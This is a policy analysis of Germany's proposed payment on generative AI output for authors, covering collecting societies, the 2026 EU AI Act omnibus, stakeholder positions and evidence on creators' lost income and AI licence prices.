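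The third argument comes from the three-step test. An exception that allows training may unreasonably harm authors if the finished models displace their work, and legislators can reduce that harm to an acceptable level by requiring payment. Germany's Federal Court of Justice used this reasoning in a 1999 case about a library service that sent out copies of articles. This argument is probably the safest of the three because the test is already part of EU law, but it justifies payment only to the extent that AI output displaces human work.

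Drexl (2025), of the Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition, gives a policy reason instead. Generative AI needs human creativity as an input, so anyone who wants to promote AI has to promote human creativity. This is a good argument for supporting creative professions, but a public fund could also do that and might spend the money on new work, whereas Germany's plan pays people for making existing works available.

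Germany's plan most resembles a compromise that Senftleben describes between individual licences and a compulsory collective payment. Every rightholder who belongs to a collecting society would receive a basic payment. She could give it up by a declaration to the society, either to sell her own licence or to keep her work out of training. Senftleben thinks this would help authors whose publishers make deals with AI companies, because they could check whether their share of the deal was more than the basic payment.

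Under Germany's proposal, the output payment goes only to people who charged nothing for training. Staats, who sits on VG Wort's executive board but writes in a personal capacity, sets almost the opposite condition, with the payment due only if the training was licensed. He would exclude AI training from the text-and-data-mining exception, so developers would have to buy licences first. The businesses that deploy AI systems would then also pay for the output. He does not regard this as paying twice, because two different companies use the works in two different ways.

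### The levy on copying devices

Staats bases the method of collection on Germany's existing levy for private copying. In return for allowing such copying, German law has required manufacturers of recording devices to pay the levy since 1965, and it now covers devices such as computers and phones as well as storage media. The levy applies to devices that people typically use for copying, and nobody checks what each buyer copies. Staats would likewise make payment depend on whether a type of work, such as novels or songs, is generally suitable for training AI, so nobody would need to trace a particular novel.

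| | Device levy | Germany's output payment |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Manufacturers, importers and dealers | Providers of generative AI services |
| What the charge is for | Private copies of protected works | Generated content that competes with human works |
| Can a rightholder refuse the use? | No | Yes, but she then gets no payment |
| Who collects | Collecting societies | Collecting societies |

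The private copying levy is good evidence that collecting societies can raise and distribute money without tracking individual uses. It is weaker evidence that a charge for AI output is justified, because a private copy of an album contains the album, whereas a generated song may contain nothing from any protected work.

The history of private copying levies also suggests that courts could spend years settling the details. In 2013 the Court of Justice was still dealing with a German dispute over printers and computers sold from 2001 onwards. In its 2010 Padawan judgment, it held that a levy may not apply indiscriminately to devices that businesses buy for purposes clearly unrelated to private copying. A software company could make a similar argument if it had to pay an output charge on a tool that writes only database queries.

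### Which output competes with human work

Cornelißen observes that advertising copy and pictures clearly compete with human work, but it is completely unclear whether program code or a list of software test cases does. The answer determines whether the cost falls mainly on marketing and design departments or also on software developers.

Senftleben's test for this is whether copyright would protect the output if a person had made it. A short story would pass, but a list of opening hours would not. Judges know this standard well, but it does not remove the doubt about code, since EU law protects computer programs as literary works. The test also measures originality rather than competition, so a bedtime story that a father generates for his daughter would pass even though he would never have paid an author to write one.

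No one could apply either standard to billions of answers one at a time. A society and a provider could instead agree on a flat share based on a sample. If 30% of a chatbot's use consisted of stories, images, songs and advertising copy, the provider in the example would pay 5% on €120 million, or €6 million. This would be a rough estimate, like the device levy. There would be little dispute over Suno's share, because it sells only music.

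### Dividing money without tracing works

Critics can fairly object that a flat payment has little to do with whose work was useful to the model. Senftleben replies that collecting societies have experience dividing money in complicated cases, and that a large publisher faces the same problem when it licenses its whole catalogue to an AI company and must share the fee among its authors.

A collecting society can distribute the money, but it may not do so fairly. Societies could use figures they already have, such as sales, broadcasts or library loans. Popular authors would then receive most of the money, although a model may have learned just as much from an obscure author. An equal share per person would avoid that, but would give someone who published one story as much as someone who has written thirty novels. Societies would also need a way to keep out people who register thousands of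 AI-generated texts as their own.

Direct licensing is not obviously fairer. It tends to favour owners of large catalogues, and Senftleben points out that they may keep the money. An author who sold her rights for a single fee may have no contractual claim to a share. A publisher could also call its agreement a "data delivery contract" and argue that its duty to share licence income doesn't apply. A small flat payment that reaches the author compares better with direct licensing than with an ideal system of tracing.

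### Payment and unwilling consent

If only people who allow training are paid, those who refuse give up money. In the invented example, a novelist who objects to AI on principle could lose €1,500 a year. A wealthy author can afford that more easily than a poor one, so the consent of many who allow training may not mean much.

In a statement to the German parliament, Initiative Urheberrecht asks that developers be required to get permission before training, with a payment for AI output in addition to the licences. Authors could refuse the use of their works and would also receive the payment. AI companies would pay more and lose access to many works.

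The government could answer that the novelist would be no worse off than she is today, when she gets nothing whether or not she opts out. Staats expects opting out to become routine in most creative fields, because rightholders gain nothing under the present exception by leaving their works available. Paying those who stay in would give them a reason to do so. Germany's condition is therefore defensible as an offer for future training.

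It is much harder to defend for models that already exist. If a developer trained on the novelist's book in 2023 and she opts out in 2028, the model still contains what it learned from her. If payment is due because each prompt draws on human works, she has as good a claim as her colleague. The same is true if a crawler missed her opt-out. Yet she would get nothing from the pool and would have to sue, facing the difficulties of proof that the output payment was meant to avoid. Legislators could fix this by basing eligibility on whether a work was available when the developer trained the model, but that would require better records than most developers publish.

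Authors may not always be the ones who decide whether to opt out. In the Suno case, LG München I's *Endurteil v. 31.07.2026* (2026) describes supplementary agreements that transfer to GEMA the exclusive right to use musical works in AI systems, including for training and in output. Staats says GEMA has opted out for its entire repertoire. The plan as reported would pay GEMA's composers nothing unless GEMA withdrew that opt-out or let members decide for themselves.

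### Higher prices and free models

Cornelißen expects providers to pass the charge on to customers. At the hypothetical rate of 5%, a subscription that now costs €20 a month would have to rise by about €1.05 to keep the provider's income the same. Most users could accept that increase. It would affect a company that sells AI services on thin margins more, especially if its model supplier had also paid the charge.

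The government warns that new rules could make the large general models underlying many AI services more expensive or restrict their availability. This warning does not appear to be specifically about the payment it proposes, and the duty to prove compliance may well be the greater risk. A company can budget for a 5% charge more easily than for the possibility that a regulator rejects its evidence and takes the model off the market.

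Open models that are free to download are a problem for any charge based on revenue. A designer can generate pictures with one on her own computer, and then there is no service provider and no revenue to charge. If many people did this to save money, the charge would raise less, but illustrators would face just as much competition.

### The collecting societies' own interest

Collecting societies would gain a potentially large new source of income to administer, and they fund themselves by deducting their costs from what they collect. They also supported the idea early. Staats presented his version at the Berlin conference in November 2025, a year before Hubig spoke there. In February 2026 GEMA told the German parliament's culture committee that a payment model must include output and that societies could play "an important role". Cornelißen finds Hubig's wording close to these proposals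 but sees no proof that the government took the idea from them.

The societies' interest is a reason to check their figures, but not to reject the idea. Senftleben, an academic, arrived at much the same design, and no provider will send €30 to each of 300,000 writers itself. The law could limit the risk by capping how much the societies deduct for costs and requiring them to publish how much reaches authors and how much goes to publishers. The cap matters because a 10% deduction from a €1 billion pool would come to €100 million a year, and distributing a flat payment should cost far less.

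## Germany's wish for looser AI Act rules and stronger copyright

Before Germany called for a new copyright law on AI, it had spent about a year asking the EU to relax the AI Act. It got much of what it wanted in July 2026, four months before the November note.

The wish for looser AI Act rules predates the current government. During their coalition talks in early 2025, the Christian Democrats (CDU/CSU) and the Social Democrats (SPD) discussed making the Act more "innovation-friendly". Sifted, a news site on European start-ups, reported this from a leaked memo. German AI start-ups supported the idea.

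### The requests of autumn 2025

Most of the Act's duties apply to high-risk AI systems. These include AI used for sensitive purposes, such as assessing job applications or loan requests, and AI used as a safety component in products such as machines, toys and medical devices. Companies that build these systems must manage the risks, keep records and, before selling a system, show that it meets the requirements. These duties were due to start in August 2026 for sensitive uses and in August 2027 for AI in products.

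Germany's digital ministry wanted to postpone AI Act rules by a year, according to MLex's *German digital ministry asks for significant softening, delays of EU AI Act*. It also wanted to lighten the duties of small and medium-sized companies and drop the fundamental rights impact assessment, in which certain users of high-risk AI examine beforehand whom it might harm.

By late October 2025 the whole government had adopted these requests. heise online's *Federal government wants to massively revise EU AI rules* describes a list of more than ten pages, which the ministries had negotiated for weeks before Berlin sent it to Brussels. One request was to let companies with up to 249 employees use a simpler quality management system, which the Act allowed only for firms with fewer than ten. heise online objects that this would free 99% of EU companies from many of the Act's duties. That seems overstated,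 because the option only simplifies one duty.

Germany also wanted to change how the EU decides which general-purpose models pose a "systemic risk", a label that gives their providers extra duties. The main criterion is how much computing power the training took, and Germany wanted to add others. This had little to do with German manufacturers. Depending on the new criteria, the change could have relieved the big American providers of these duties or imposed them on more of those companies.

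At a summit in Berlin on 18 November 2025, German digital minister Karsten Wildberger said he preferred a "learn-by-mistakes" approach, in which companies first build products and then check carefully that they are safe (Armangau and Genovese, 2025, *France and Germany support simplification push for digital rules*). The French digital minister announced at the same summit that both countries backed a one-year delay to the AI Act's high-risk rules (Brandstätter, 2025, *12-month delay for EU AI Act's high-risk regime*). France later signed the November 2026 note too, so Germany is not alone in wanting both looser AI Act rules and stronger copyright.

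### Merz and industrial AI

Chancellor Friedrich Merz wanted to loosen the AI Act as well as delay it. On 19 April 2026, at the Hannover Messe industrial fair, he promised to try to free industrial AI from the "too narrow corset" of EU rules, as heise online's *Chancellor Merz* translates it. He argued that when the EU planned the Act, nobody had foreseen how widely companies would use AI. He also made a distinction relevant to the copyright question, saying that industrial AI needed more freedom than other areas such as consumer use, according to Reuters' *Germany's Merz says industrial AI needs less stringent EU regulation* (2026).

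Manufacturers complained mainly about double regulation. A company that sells a robot arm already has to follow the EU's machinery rules, and the AI Act would have added a second set of requirements for the software. Siemens and Bosch stood to gain from an exemption. heise online's *Blockade in Brussels* also reports the reply of the TÜV Association, whose members earn money by testing products. The association expected separate rules for each industry to take years to write and result in a patchwork.

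Merz did not persuade the other governments. Table.Media's *Industrial AI* (2026) reports that the member states rejected any weakening of the rules for industrial AI on 23 April. But the centre-right group in the European Parliament, to which the CDU and CSU belong, made the same demand as Merz, and the talks between Parliament and the Council collapsed over it in the early hours of 29 April.

His coalition partner, the SPD, opposed him. A day before those talks, its group in the German parliament sent European lawmakers a letter marked "VERY URGENT!", according to Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #101*. The Social Democrats urged them to oppose any weakening of the Act's common rules, arguing that exemptions would leave gaps in protection and help foreign companies more than European ones.

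### What the omnibus changed

Negotiators reached a compromise early on 7 May, after another long dispute about industrial AI, as Table.Media's *AI Omnibus* (2026) reports. The Council gave its final approval on 29 June. The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the digital omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July, just before the first high-risk rules would have started.

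| What Germany wanted | What the omnibus did |
|---|---|
| High-risk rules one year later: August 2027 for sensitive uses, August 2028 for AI in regulated products | December 2027 for sensitive uses such as biometrics, August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
| Machinery and medical devices under their own laws instead of the AI Act | Moved machinery, but not medical devices |
| Simpler quality management for all small and medium-sized companies | Granted |
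| Wider freedom to test AI in real conditions | Allowed more such testing, with safeguards |
| No fundamental rights impact assessment | No such change among those the recitals explain |
| New criteria for systemic risk | No such change among those the recitals explain |

Germany got the one-year delay it had asked for, plus four extra months for sensitive uses. The relief for machinery is smaller than it looks. Under the original Act, an AI camera that stops a metal press when a hand comes too close would have had to meet the high-risk requirements if the press needed an outside assessment. The manufacturer now follows only the machinery rules, but the Commission must add matching requirements for such AI to those rules by 2 August 2028. The Act's own rules for AI in products start on the same day, so there should be no gap in protection unless the Commission is late.

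The omnibus also narrows the definition of a safety component, so AI that only makes the press faster or easier to use will normally stay outside the high-risk rules. For products that remain under the Act, the Commission has until August 2027 to specify where another law already gives equal protection, so that companies do not have to meet the same requirement twice.

In a speech to the electrical and digital industry on 20 May, Merz took credit for pushing to exempt machines largely from the Act (Merz, 2026, *Rede von Bundeskanzler Friedrich Merz*). He said manufacturers in Germany could now make full use of AI, and he did not mention copyright.

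The omnibus left the Act's two copyright duties for model providers unchanged. It gave providers of generative AI systems already on the market four more months, until 2 December 2026, to mark the systems' output as AI-generated.

### Who holds which file in Berlin

| Area | Minister | Party | Part in the two efforts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Culture and media | Wolfram Weimer | None, chosen by the CDU | Led the November note |
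| Justice | Stefanie Hubig | SPD | Responsible for copyright, outlined the output payment |
| Digital affairs | Karsten Wildberger | CDU | Responsible for the AI Act, first proposed the delay |
| Economics | Katherina Reiche | CDU | Represents industry's interests |

Weimer is a minister of state in the chancellery, so he works directly under Merz. The CDU's side of the government therefore includes both the politicians who campaigned to loosen the AI Act and the minister who took the copyright call to Brussels. The SPD's position is simpler, since its members of parliament wanted to keep the AI Act strict and its justice minister wants AI companies to pay. Merz and Wildberger made most of the public case for relaxing the Act, and Reiche was much less visible.

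Both aims also fit the coalition agreement of 2025. The parties planned a strategy with the federal states to use AI's cultural and economic potential while protecting copyright, according to CMS's *AI in the 2025 coalition agreement*. They also wanted AI-generated content always to be identifiable, which is slightly at odds with the extra four months for marking it. They agreed that authors must receive appropriate remuneration for the use of their works in developing generative AI. A fee for training would match that wording more closely than Hubig's output payment, but she considers a rule on training alone too weak.

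Weimer's other plans help explain why he took up copyright. In May 2026 the cabinet approved his bill to make larger streaming services, probably eleven of them, invest 8% of their annual net revenue in European films and series. His case for AI payments is similar, since both plans would make companies that earn money from culture, many of them American, help finance it.

The Commission objected to the streaming bill in September. Rudl (2026), in *EU-Kommission legt Weimer Steine in den Weg*, reports that the Commission suspected Germany of wanting to strengthen its own film industry more than Europe's cultural diversity. It also found too little evidence for the size of the obligation. An EU law on AI payments would avoid the first objection because it would not favour one country's producers, but someone would still have to justify the rate.

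Germany's ministries have often failed to agree on a common position in Brussels. In October 2025 Reiche signed a letter with Italy asking the Commission to change the planned end of sales of new combustion-engine cars. The SPD learned of the letter from reporters, according to *German Cabinet splits over EU combustion engine ban letter* (Dahl and Hülsemann, 2025). Merz's government had introduced new procedures to prevent such surprises and the abstentions that often follow, but Ifri (2026), a French foreign policy institute, found that they did not work as well as promised in the government's first months.

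No comparable quarrel over the copyright call has become public. The government answered the Commission's copyright consultation with a joint position, so the ministries at least agreed on a text. The proposal sets no rate, which makes it easier to agree on than a bill that does.

### Whether the two aims conflict

The two aims hardly overlap in law. The AI Act's high-risk rules concern product safety, and for machinery they fall largely on German manufacturers. The output payment would fall on providers of generative AI, and most of the big ones are American. A government can reasonably want to reduce paperwork for machinery makers while getting more money to songwriters.

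Merz's view of industrial AI supports this. In his May speech he repeated a remark by Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, that Germans underestimate the data held by their medium-sized companies. Under the current proposals, a manufacturer that trains a model on ten years of its own sensor readings would not have to pay writers.

Looser AI Act rules and stronger copyright both serve German interests, since Germany has many machine builders and many authors but few providers of large models. The combination is less convincing as a principle. Merz also told the industry that regulation must make innovation possible and must not limit potential, and an American provider could quote that statement to argue against the output payment.

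The separation also does not hold when German companies buy AI from the providers that would have to pay. Suppose a machine builder pays €30 a month for an AI subscription for each of its 2,000 employees, or €720,000 a year. If the charge were 5% and the provider passed all of it on, the company would pay about €38,000 more, which is less than one engineer's salary. The increase would be smaller if the charge excluded technical manuals and program code, which may not compete with creative work. At rates like this, the payment alone would not undo much of what German industry gained from the omnibus.

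A few of the companies that would pay are European. Black Forest Labs, a German developer, makes image generators whose output competes directly with illustrators' work. A revenue-based charge would treat it like its American rivals, but a fixed cost, such as an audit of how it trained its models, would be a greater burden for a small company than for Google.

The government is aware of the tension. In the same answer that proposed the payment, it warned that new rules could make large general models more expensive or scarcer, Cornelißen reports. The warning could reflect doubts about the plan in a digital or economics ministry, but it may equally be the justice ministry's own caution. Scarcity would hurt industry more than higher prices, because a company whose provider withdrew its best model from the EU would have to rebuild every tool that depends on it.

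The main conflict is over the duty to prove compliance with copyright law, which Germany wants for every model offered in the EU. Wildberger's approach to the AI Act is nearly the opposite, since he wants companies to build first and check afterwards. The output payment fits his approach fairly well because a provider can release its model and pay as it earns. A duty of proof could keep the model off the market until someone had examined how the developer handled billions of files.

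How serious this becomes depends on what would count as proof. EU law lets manufacturers of many ordinary products declare that their products meet the rules, and the authorities check later if they have doubts. A similar copyright duty would cost German industry little. It would also give less protection to a novelist who had opted out, because she would depend on an authority choosing to check the right company.

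## Reactions to the call, and the evidence on income and costs

Europe's collecting societies welcomed the November note within days. Schlinger reports that GESAC called it "a strong signal" and saw growing recognition that authors need legislation to secure their rights and pay. Tobias Holzmüller, GEMA's chief executive, called it a significant step and thanked Weimer for his leading role. He wrote that Europe was finally making progress on laws against the "theft" of copyrighted content by AI.

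"Theft" claims more than the courts have found, since much copying for training may be lawful under the text-and-data-mining exception.

The societies' approval was predictable, since they would probably administer any new payment. GESAC had already welcomed remarks made in May by Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen, who accepted that existing rules needed additional targeted measures and said she wanted a flourishing licensing market. In its November comment, as reported, GESAC did not say whether it preferred a licensing market or a statutory payment.

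CCIA Europe and Bitkom, two of the main technology associations, had made no known comment on the November note by early December. Both had defended the current rules earlier in the year. The positions described below, from authors, press publishers, AI companies and research groups, also predate the note, and most come from the Commission's consultations.

### Unpaid use and substitution

Authors' groups object that AI developers use authors' work without paying and then sell a service that competes with them. Initiative Urheberrecht, whose 44 member organisations represent more than 140,000 creators and performers in Germany, told the Commission that the professions face "converging but distinct harms". For example, a translator may lose a commission to AI, or be paid less to correct its draft. A composer of background music competes with AI-generated tracks, and a newspaper loses readers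 who would have seen its advertising.

News Media Europe's *Contribution to the Call for Evidence on Copyright* (2026) argues that democratic resilience and Europe's AI ambitions both depend on reliable journalism. If chatbots take away the income that pays for reporting, they will have less new reporting to draw on.

*The Battle for Data* (Biga, 2026), a policy brief for the Lisbon Council funded by Meta, argues that training is not necessarily the most effective point at which to protect rightholders, because copyright also applies to what the system generates. That protects authors when a model copies their work, but it doesn't help an illustrator who loses a commission to a generated picture that copies nobody.

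Biga is more persuasive when he rejects the usual talk of "balance". He writes that easier access to data means smaller direct benefits for its owners, and that no rule can maximise both. He thinks the EU's opt-out is a reasonable compromise, though a completely free exception would add more to GDP. Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much authors lose and how much developers would lose if they had to pay.

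### Uncertainty and cost for developers

CCIA Europe's *Refocusing the EU copyright framework on its core purposes* (2026) asks the Commission to keep the current rules, which it describes as both strong protection for rightholders and a key enabler of AI innovation. The association's members include Google, Meta and Amazon. After Parliament's resolution in March, Boniface de Champris, the association's AI policy lead, told Brussels Signal (2026) that "the last thing the EU needs right now is more complexity".

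CCIA Europe warns that mandatory permission or broad licensing would act as a "compliance tax". Its best example is start-ups, which it says could not negotiate complex licences with major publishers. If each licence took €5,000 of lawyers' time, a start-up that needed 200 licences would spend €1 million before paying for the works themselves, and a company a thousand times its size would spend the same.

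This is a good argument against having to ask every rightholder for permission, but a much weaker one against a payment based on revenue, since a 5% charge would cost a start-up with €1 million in sales only €50,000. Not all European developers regard payment as ruinous, since Mistral itself proposed a levy.

In its *Update on AI & Copyright* (2026), the German digital association Bitkom sees no need to turn lawful data analysis into a "permission-based system". It discusses a payment duty separately, among ideas outside the existing legal framework. ITIF, a Washington think tank that technology companies help to fund, likewise treats mandatory payment as a further intervention on top of rules the EU is still implementing (*Comments to European Commission Regarding the Copyright Environment in Europe*, 2026).

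Both sides complain of legal uncertainty, but they want it resolved differently. In comments on Parliament's draft resolution, the European Alliance for Research Excellence advised against reopening a debate that had "already been resolved", because the Commission had confirmed that the text and data mining exception applies to generative AI (EARE (2025)). Two months later, the Munich court held that the exception does not cover memorised lyrics. If the law stays as it is, developers will therefore lack certainty until the Court of Justice rules, whereas a clear duty to pay might provide it.

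Competition with the United States makes the cost argument more urgent. Encompass' *Copyright Is becoming industrial policy* reports that the US Department of Justice intervened on 1 September 2026 in The New York Times' lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft. The department asked the court to treat the training of large language models as fair use and warned that a stricter approach would slow science, reduce prosperity and weaken national security.

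A charge on EU sales could take a larger share of total revenue from European AI providers than from American ones, even if it treats both alike. If a French developer earns 80% of its revenue in the EU and an American rival earns 20% there, a 5% charge on EU sales takes 4% of the French company's total revenue and 1% of the American's.

### Research and libraries

Research groups, which already consider European law too strict, fear that a law written for commercial chatbots will also restrict universities. Wyber, of the library campaign Knowledge Rights 21, notes that researchers in Japan, Singapore and the United States can share digitised material from machine-learning projects and give it to reviewers. In the EU, this may infringe the right to make works available to the public. If a university trains a model on twentieth-century newspapers, for instance, another team may be unable to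 check the results without getting the same newspapers itself.

Wyber also complains about digital locks. European researchers can ask a court or a local authority to have a lock removed, but the procedure is so cumbersome that few try, and many study fewer texts instead.

These problems come from the present law, and requiring commercial services to pay would not by itself make them worse. Legislators could exempt non-profit research, and a charge on revenue would raise nothing from a model that a university offers for free. Research would be in more danger if legislators narrowed the exceptions to help rightholders sell licences. The library groups and COMMUNIA, which had urged members of Parliament to reject the March resolution, therefore have more to fear from a consent requirement than from a charge.

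Creative Commons accepts a levy but not a remuneration right. It proposes a general fund for the "open information ecosystem". No individual would have a claim to the money. The fund could support freely available material whose contributors belong to no collecting society, and it would avoid dividing small sums among millions of people. But authors' groups want to replace the income of people such as translators who have lost commissions, and a general fund would not do that.

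### Forecasts of creators' losses

The most widely quoted estimate dates from December 2024. CISAC, the worldwide federation of collecting societies, paid the consultancy PMP Strategy to forecast generative AI's effect on music and audiovisual creators. PMP Strategy estimated that 24% of music creators' revenue and 21% of audiovisual creators' revenue would be at risk by 2028. It forecast a cumulative loss of €22 billion over five years, including €10 billion in music.

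These numbers are projections that depend on the consultants' assumptions about how much generated content would sell and how much of it would replace human work. For 2028, the consultants expected generated music to take about 20% of the revenue of conventional streaming platforms and about 60% of the revenue of music libraries, which supply background tracks for films and advertising.

Data from the French streaming service Deezer allow a rough check of the streaming forecast. In November 2025 Deezer received about 50,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, around a third of all new uploads, but they accounted for only about 0.5% of streams, most of which Deezer considered fraudulent. Listening could still rise quickly before 2028, and Deezer is only one platform, but 0.5% is far below 20%. The figure for music libraries is easier to believe, because an advertising agency that needs a short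 piece of background music rarely cares who plays it.

CISAC's own accounts show that its members' collections rose by 6.6% in 2024, to almost €14 billion. When the forecast appeared, the societies' figures did not yet show a fall in creators' total income. The forecast could still be right, because income can grow and still be lower than it would have been without AI.

### Readers lost to AI answers

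Evidence on news sites is better because researchers can observe clicks. The Pew Research Center, a US non-profit, analysed the March 2025 browsing of 900 US adults, including almost 69,000 Google searches. Users clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits to results pages with an AI summary, compared with 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked on a link inside the summary in only 1% of visits to pages that had one.

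The difference is large, but the summaries did not cause all of it. Google shows them more often for some questions than for others, and a person who asks how many grams are in an ounce would probably not have clicked on anything even without a summary. To measure the effect of the summaries alone, a researcher would have to switch them on and off at random for the same kinds of search, and Google is best placed to do that.

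Visits from Google search to more than 2,500 news sites fell by a third in the year to November 2025, according to data from the analytics company Chartbeat that the Reuters Institute at Oxford published in January 2026. The comparison begins in the month of an American presidential election, when interest in news was unusually high, so the decline due to AI is probably smaller.

In *The Impact of LLMs on Online News Consumption and Production* (2025), the economists Hangcheng Zhao and Ron Berman found a moderate fall in traffic to news publishers after August 2024. They also found that large publishers that blocked AI crawlers had about 14% fewer visits from human readers as a result, compared with those that did not. They found no sign yet that publishers were advertising fewer editorial jobs.

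The result on blocking supports Schrepel's doubts about publishers' bargaining power, since a newspaper that blocks AI crawlers may lose readers. The comparison is stronger evidence than a before-and-after count, but publishers chose whether to block, and those that did may have differed from the rest in other ways that affected their traffic.

None of these studies estimates how much income publishers lose when visits fall. A subscriber who reads one fewer article still pays the same, while a free site loses an advertising impression with each lost visit. A rule to pay publishers for diverted readers would need such an estimate.

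### Freelance and creative income

The launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 provided a natural experiment on freelancers, because it affected some occupations much more than others. Xiang Hui, Oren Reshef and Luofeng Zhou compared writers, editors and similar freelancers on the platform Upwork with freelancers in less exposed occupations. After the launch, the exposed group received about 2% fewer jobs a month and earned about 5% less. Image generators had a similar effect on designers. Highly rated freelancers were no better protected than others.

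Ozge Demirci, Jonas Hannane and Xinrong Zhu found a sharper fall in demand when they examined over a million job posts on a large freelancing platform between July 2021 and July 2023. Posts for work that AI could easily automate, such as writing, fell by 21% relative to posts for manual-intensive work. Posts for image creation fell by 17% after image generators arrived.

Both designs can show that AI caused the change, provided the occupations would otherwise have followed similar trends. But the studies cover the models of 2023, which were far weaker than today's. The present effect could be much larger, though some freelancers have since moved to other work or use AI themselves. The findings also may not apply to novelists or composers, who earn royalties for years from one piece, while a freelancer on such a platform sells hours of work.

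Surveys cover those other authors, but they are weaker evidence of what caused a change in income. In a University of Cambridge survey published in November 2025, 39% of 258 published British novelists said generative AI had reduced their income. Many of them probably cannot tell whether a weak year was due to AI, a smaller marketing budget or a less popular book. Novelists who were worried about AI may also have been more willing to answer.

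This evidence shows that AI replaces some human work, but not that unlicensed training is the cause. Copywriters would have lost the same jobs to ChatGPT if its developer had bought a licence for every text it used, and only those whose writing was in the dataset would have received a fee. Evidence of lost work is therefore an argument for a payment linked to competition rather than for licences as such.

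Training AI on people's work can also affect how much they create. In 2020 the photo platform Unsplash released a dataset of its users' pictures for machine learning. Christian Peukert and colleagues compared photographers whose pictures were in the dataset with others on the platform. Those whose pictures were included left at a higher rate and uploaded new pictures more slowly. The photographers had been giving their pictures away, so fear of losing sales can hardly explain all of this. The finding suggests that some people object to the use itself, and a small payment might not win them back.

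### What licences have cost

Market prices are one possible guide to "appropriate" payment. Most contracts are secret, but companies and journalists have disclosed enough to indicate the rough range.

| Agreement | Reported price | Roughly |
|---|---|---|
| News Corp and OpenAI, 2024 | Over $250 million for five years, partly in credits for OpenAI's services | $50 million a year |
| The New York Times and Amazon, 2025 | $20 to 25 million a year | The same |
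| HarperCollins and an AI company, 2024 | $5,000 per book for three years, half of it to the author | $830 a year for the author |
| Freepik, a picture archive, 2024 | 2 to 4 cents per image | $10 to 20 for 500 images |
| Anthropic's settlement with authors, 2025 | $1.5 billion for about 500,000 books | $3,000 per book, once |

The last row is a settlement rather than a licence. Anthropic had downloaded the books from pirate libraries, and American law allows damages of up to $150,000 per work for wilful infringement. The sum reflects the risk of such damages. Lawyers' fees and publishers' shares come out of it before the author gets anything.

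The news agreements can cover the display of articles in a chatbot's answers and a steady supply of new articles as well as training, so nobody outside the companies knows how much of the payment was for training. AI companies also sign these agreements only with publishers they want as partners. Cornelißen points out that small rightholders will never negotiate with an AI corporation, and for them the market price is in effect zero.

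The prices also depend on the law that legislators are thinking of changing. A developer that can copy most of the web for free will pay only for what it cannot get that way, such as a large closed archive or protection from a lawsuit. Prices would rise if the EU required consent, while a fixed charge might mean that many of these deals never happen. Existing contracts can show that some AI companies are able to pay, but not what rate would be right for everyone.

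### Studies for the European Parliament

While working on Axel Voss's draft, Parliament's legal affairs committee commissioned a study by the law professor Nicola Lucchi, which was published on 9 July 2025. According to Jones Day's *European Parliament's New Study on Generative AI and Copyright*, Lucchi concludes that large-scale AI training goes far beyond the text-and-data-mining exceptions and that the opt-out does not suit such training. Lucchi urges legislators to put more weight on consent, payment and transparency. The study is a legal analysis and does not estimate lost income, so it cannot help to set a rate. Lucchi also interprets the exception more strictly than Szpunar later did.

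Peukert, who worked on the Unsplash research, wrote an economic study for the same committee later in 2025. He favoured a statutory licence, under which developers may use works without asking but must pay. Economists often like such licences because they avoid the cost of millions of negotiations and keep datasets broad. Parliament nevertheless insisted in March 2026 that rightholders must stay free to refuse. The photographers who left Unsplash are an economic reason to take that wish seriously.

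### The effect of a payment duty on AI development

No study appears to have measured how a duty to pay affects AI development, mainly because researchers have had no country to study where a large AI industry had been under such a duty for years. The claims that payment would drive developers out of Europe and that they would hardly notice it are therefore both predictions.

The British government tried to estimate the effects of changing its copyright law but made little progress. Its consultation offered options including no change, licensing in all cases and a broad exception for data mining. The UK government's *Copyright and artificial intelligence impact assessment* calls the effect of existing copyright law on the economy "uncertain" and describes the present rules as "potentially limiting growth". The consultation could not resolve that uncertainty. According to the UK government's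 *Report on copyright and artificial intelligence*, many responses repeated or built on template letters. Such letters show how well a group can organise, but they don't measure how much it would lose. The same caution applies to the 359 responses in which Open Future found a position on AI and copyright.

The closest available evidence is on permission in academic research. Christian Handke, Lucie Guibault and Joan-Josep Vallbé compared countries and found that data mining made up a smaller share of research output where researchers needed the rightholder's express consent. This supports the library groups' complaint. It is weak evidence about the effect of a charge on a chatbot that already earns money, because a company that owes a percentage of its sales does not have to find rightholders and ask their permission before it starts.

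Comparing whole countries' AI industries is harder still. The United States has fair use and leading AI developers, but it also has more investment capital and computing power than Europe. Japan has had one of the world's broadest copyright exceptions for machine learning since 2019 and has not produced a comparable industry. Permissive copyright law is evidently not enough to create one, though it may help. Any estimate of copyright law's effect on GDP has to separate that effect from those of capital and computing power.

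The effects of a future EU law could be easier to measure if a directive let member states introduce the payment at different times. Researchers could then compare prices, new services and authors' income in early and late countries, whereas a simultaneous start in all 27 would leave no unaffected EU country for comparison. But many AI services launch across the whole EU at once, so even comparing early and late countries would probably show more about authors' income than about which models companies chose to build.
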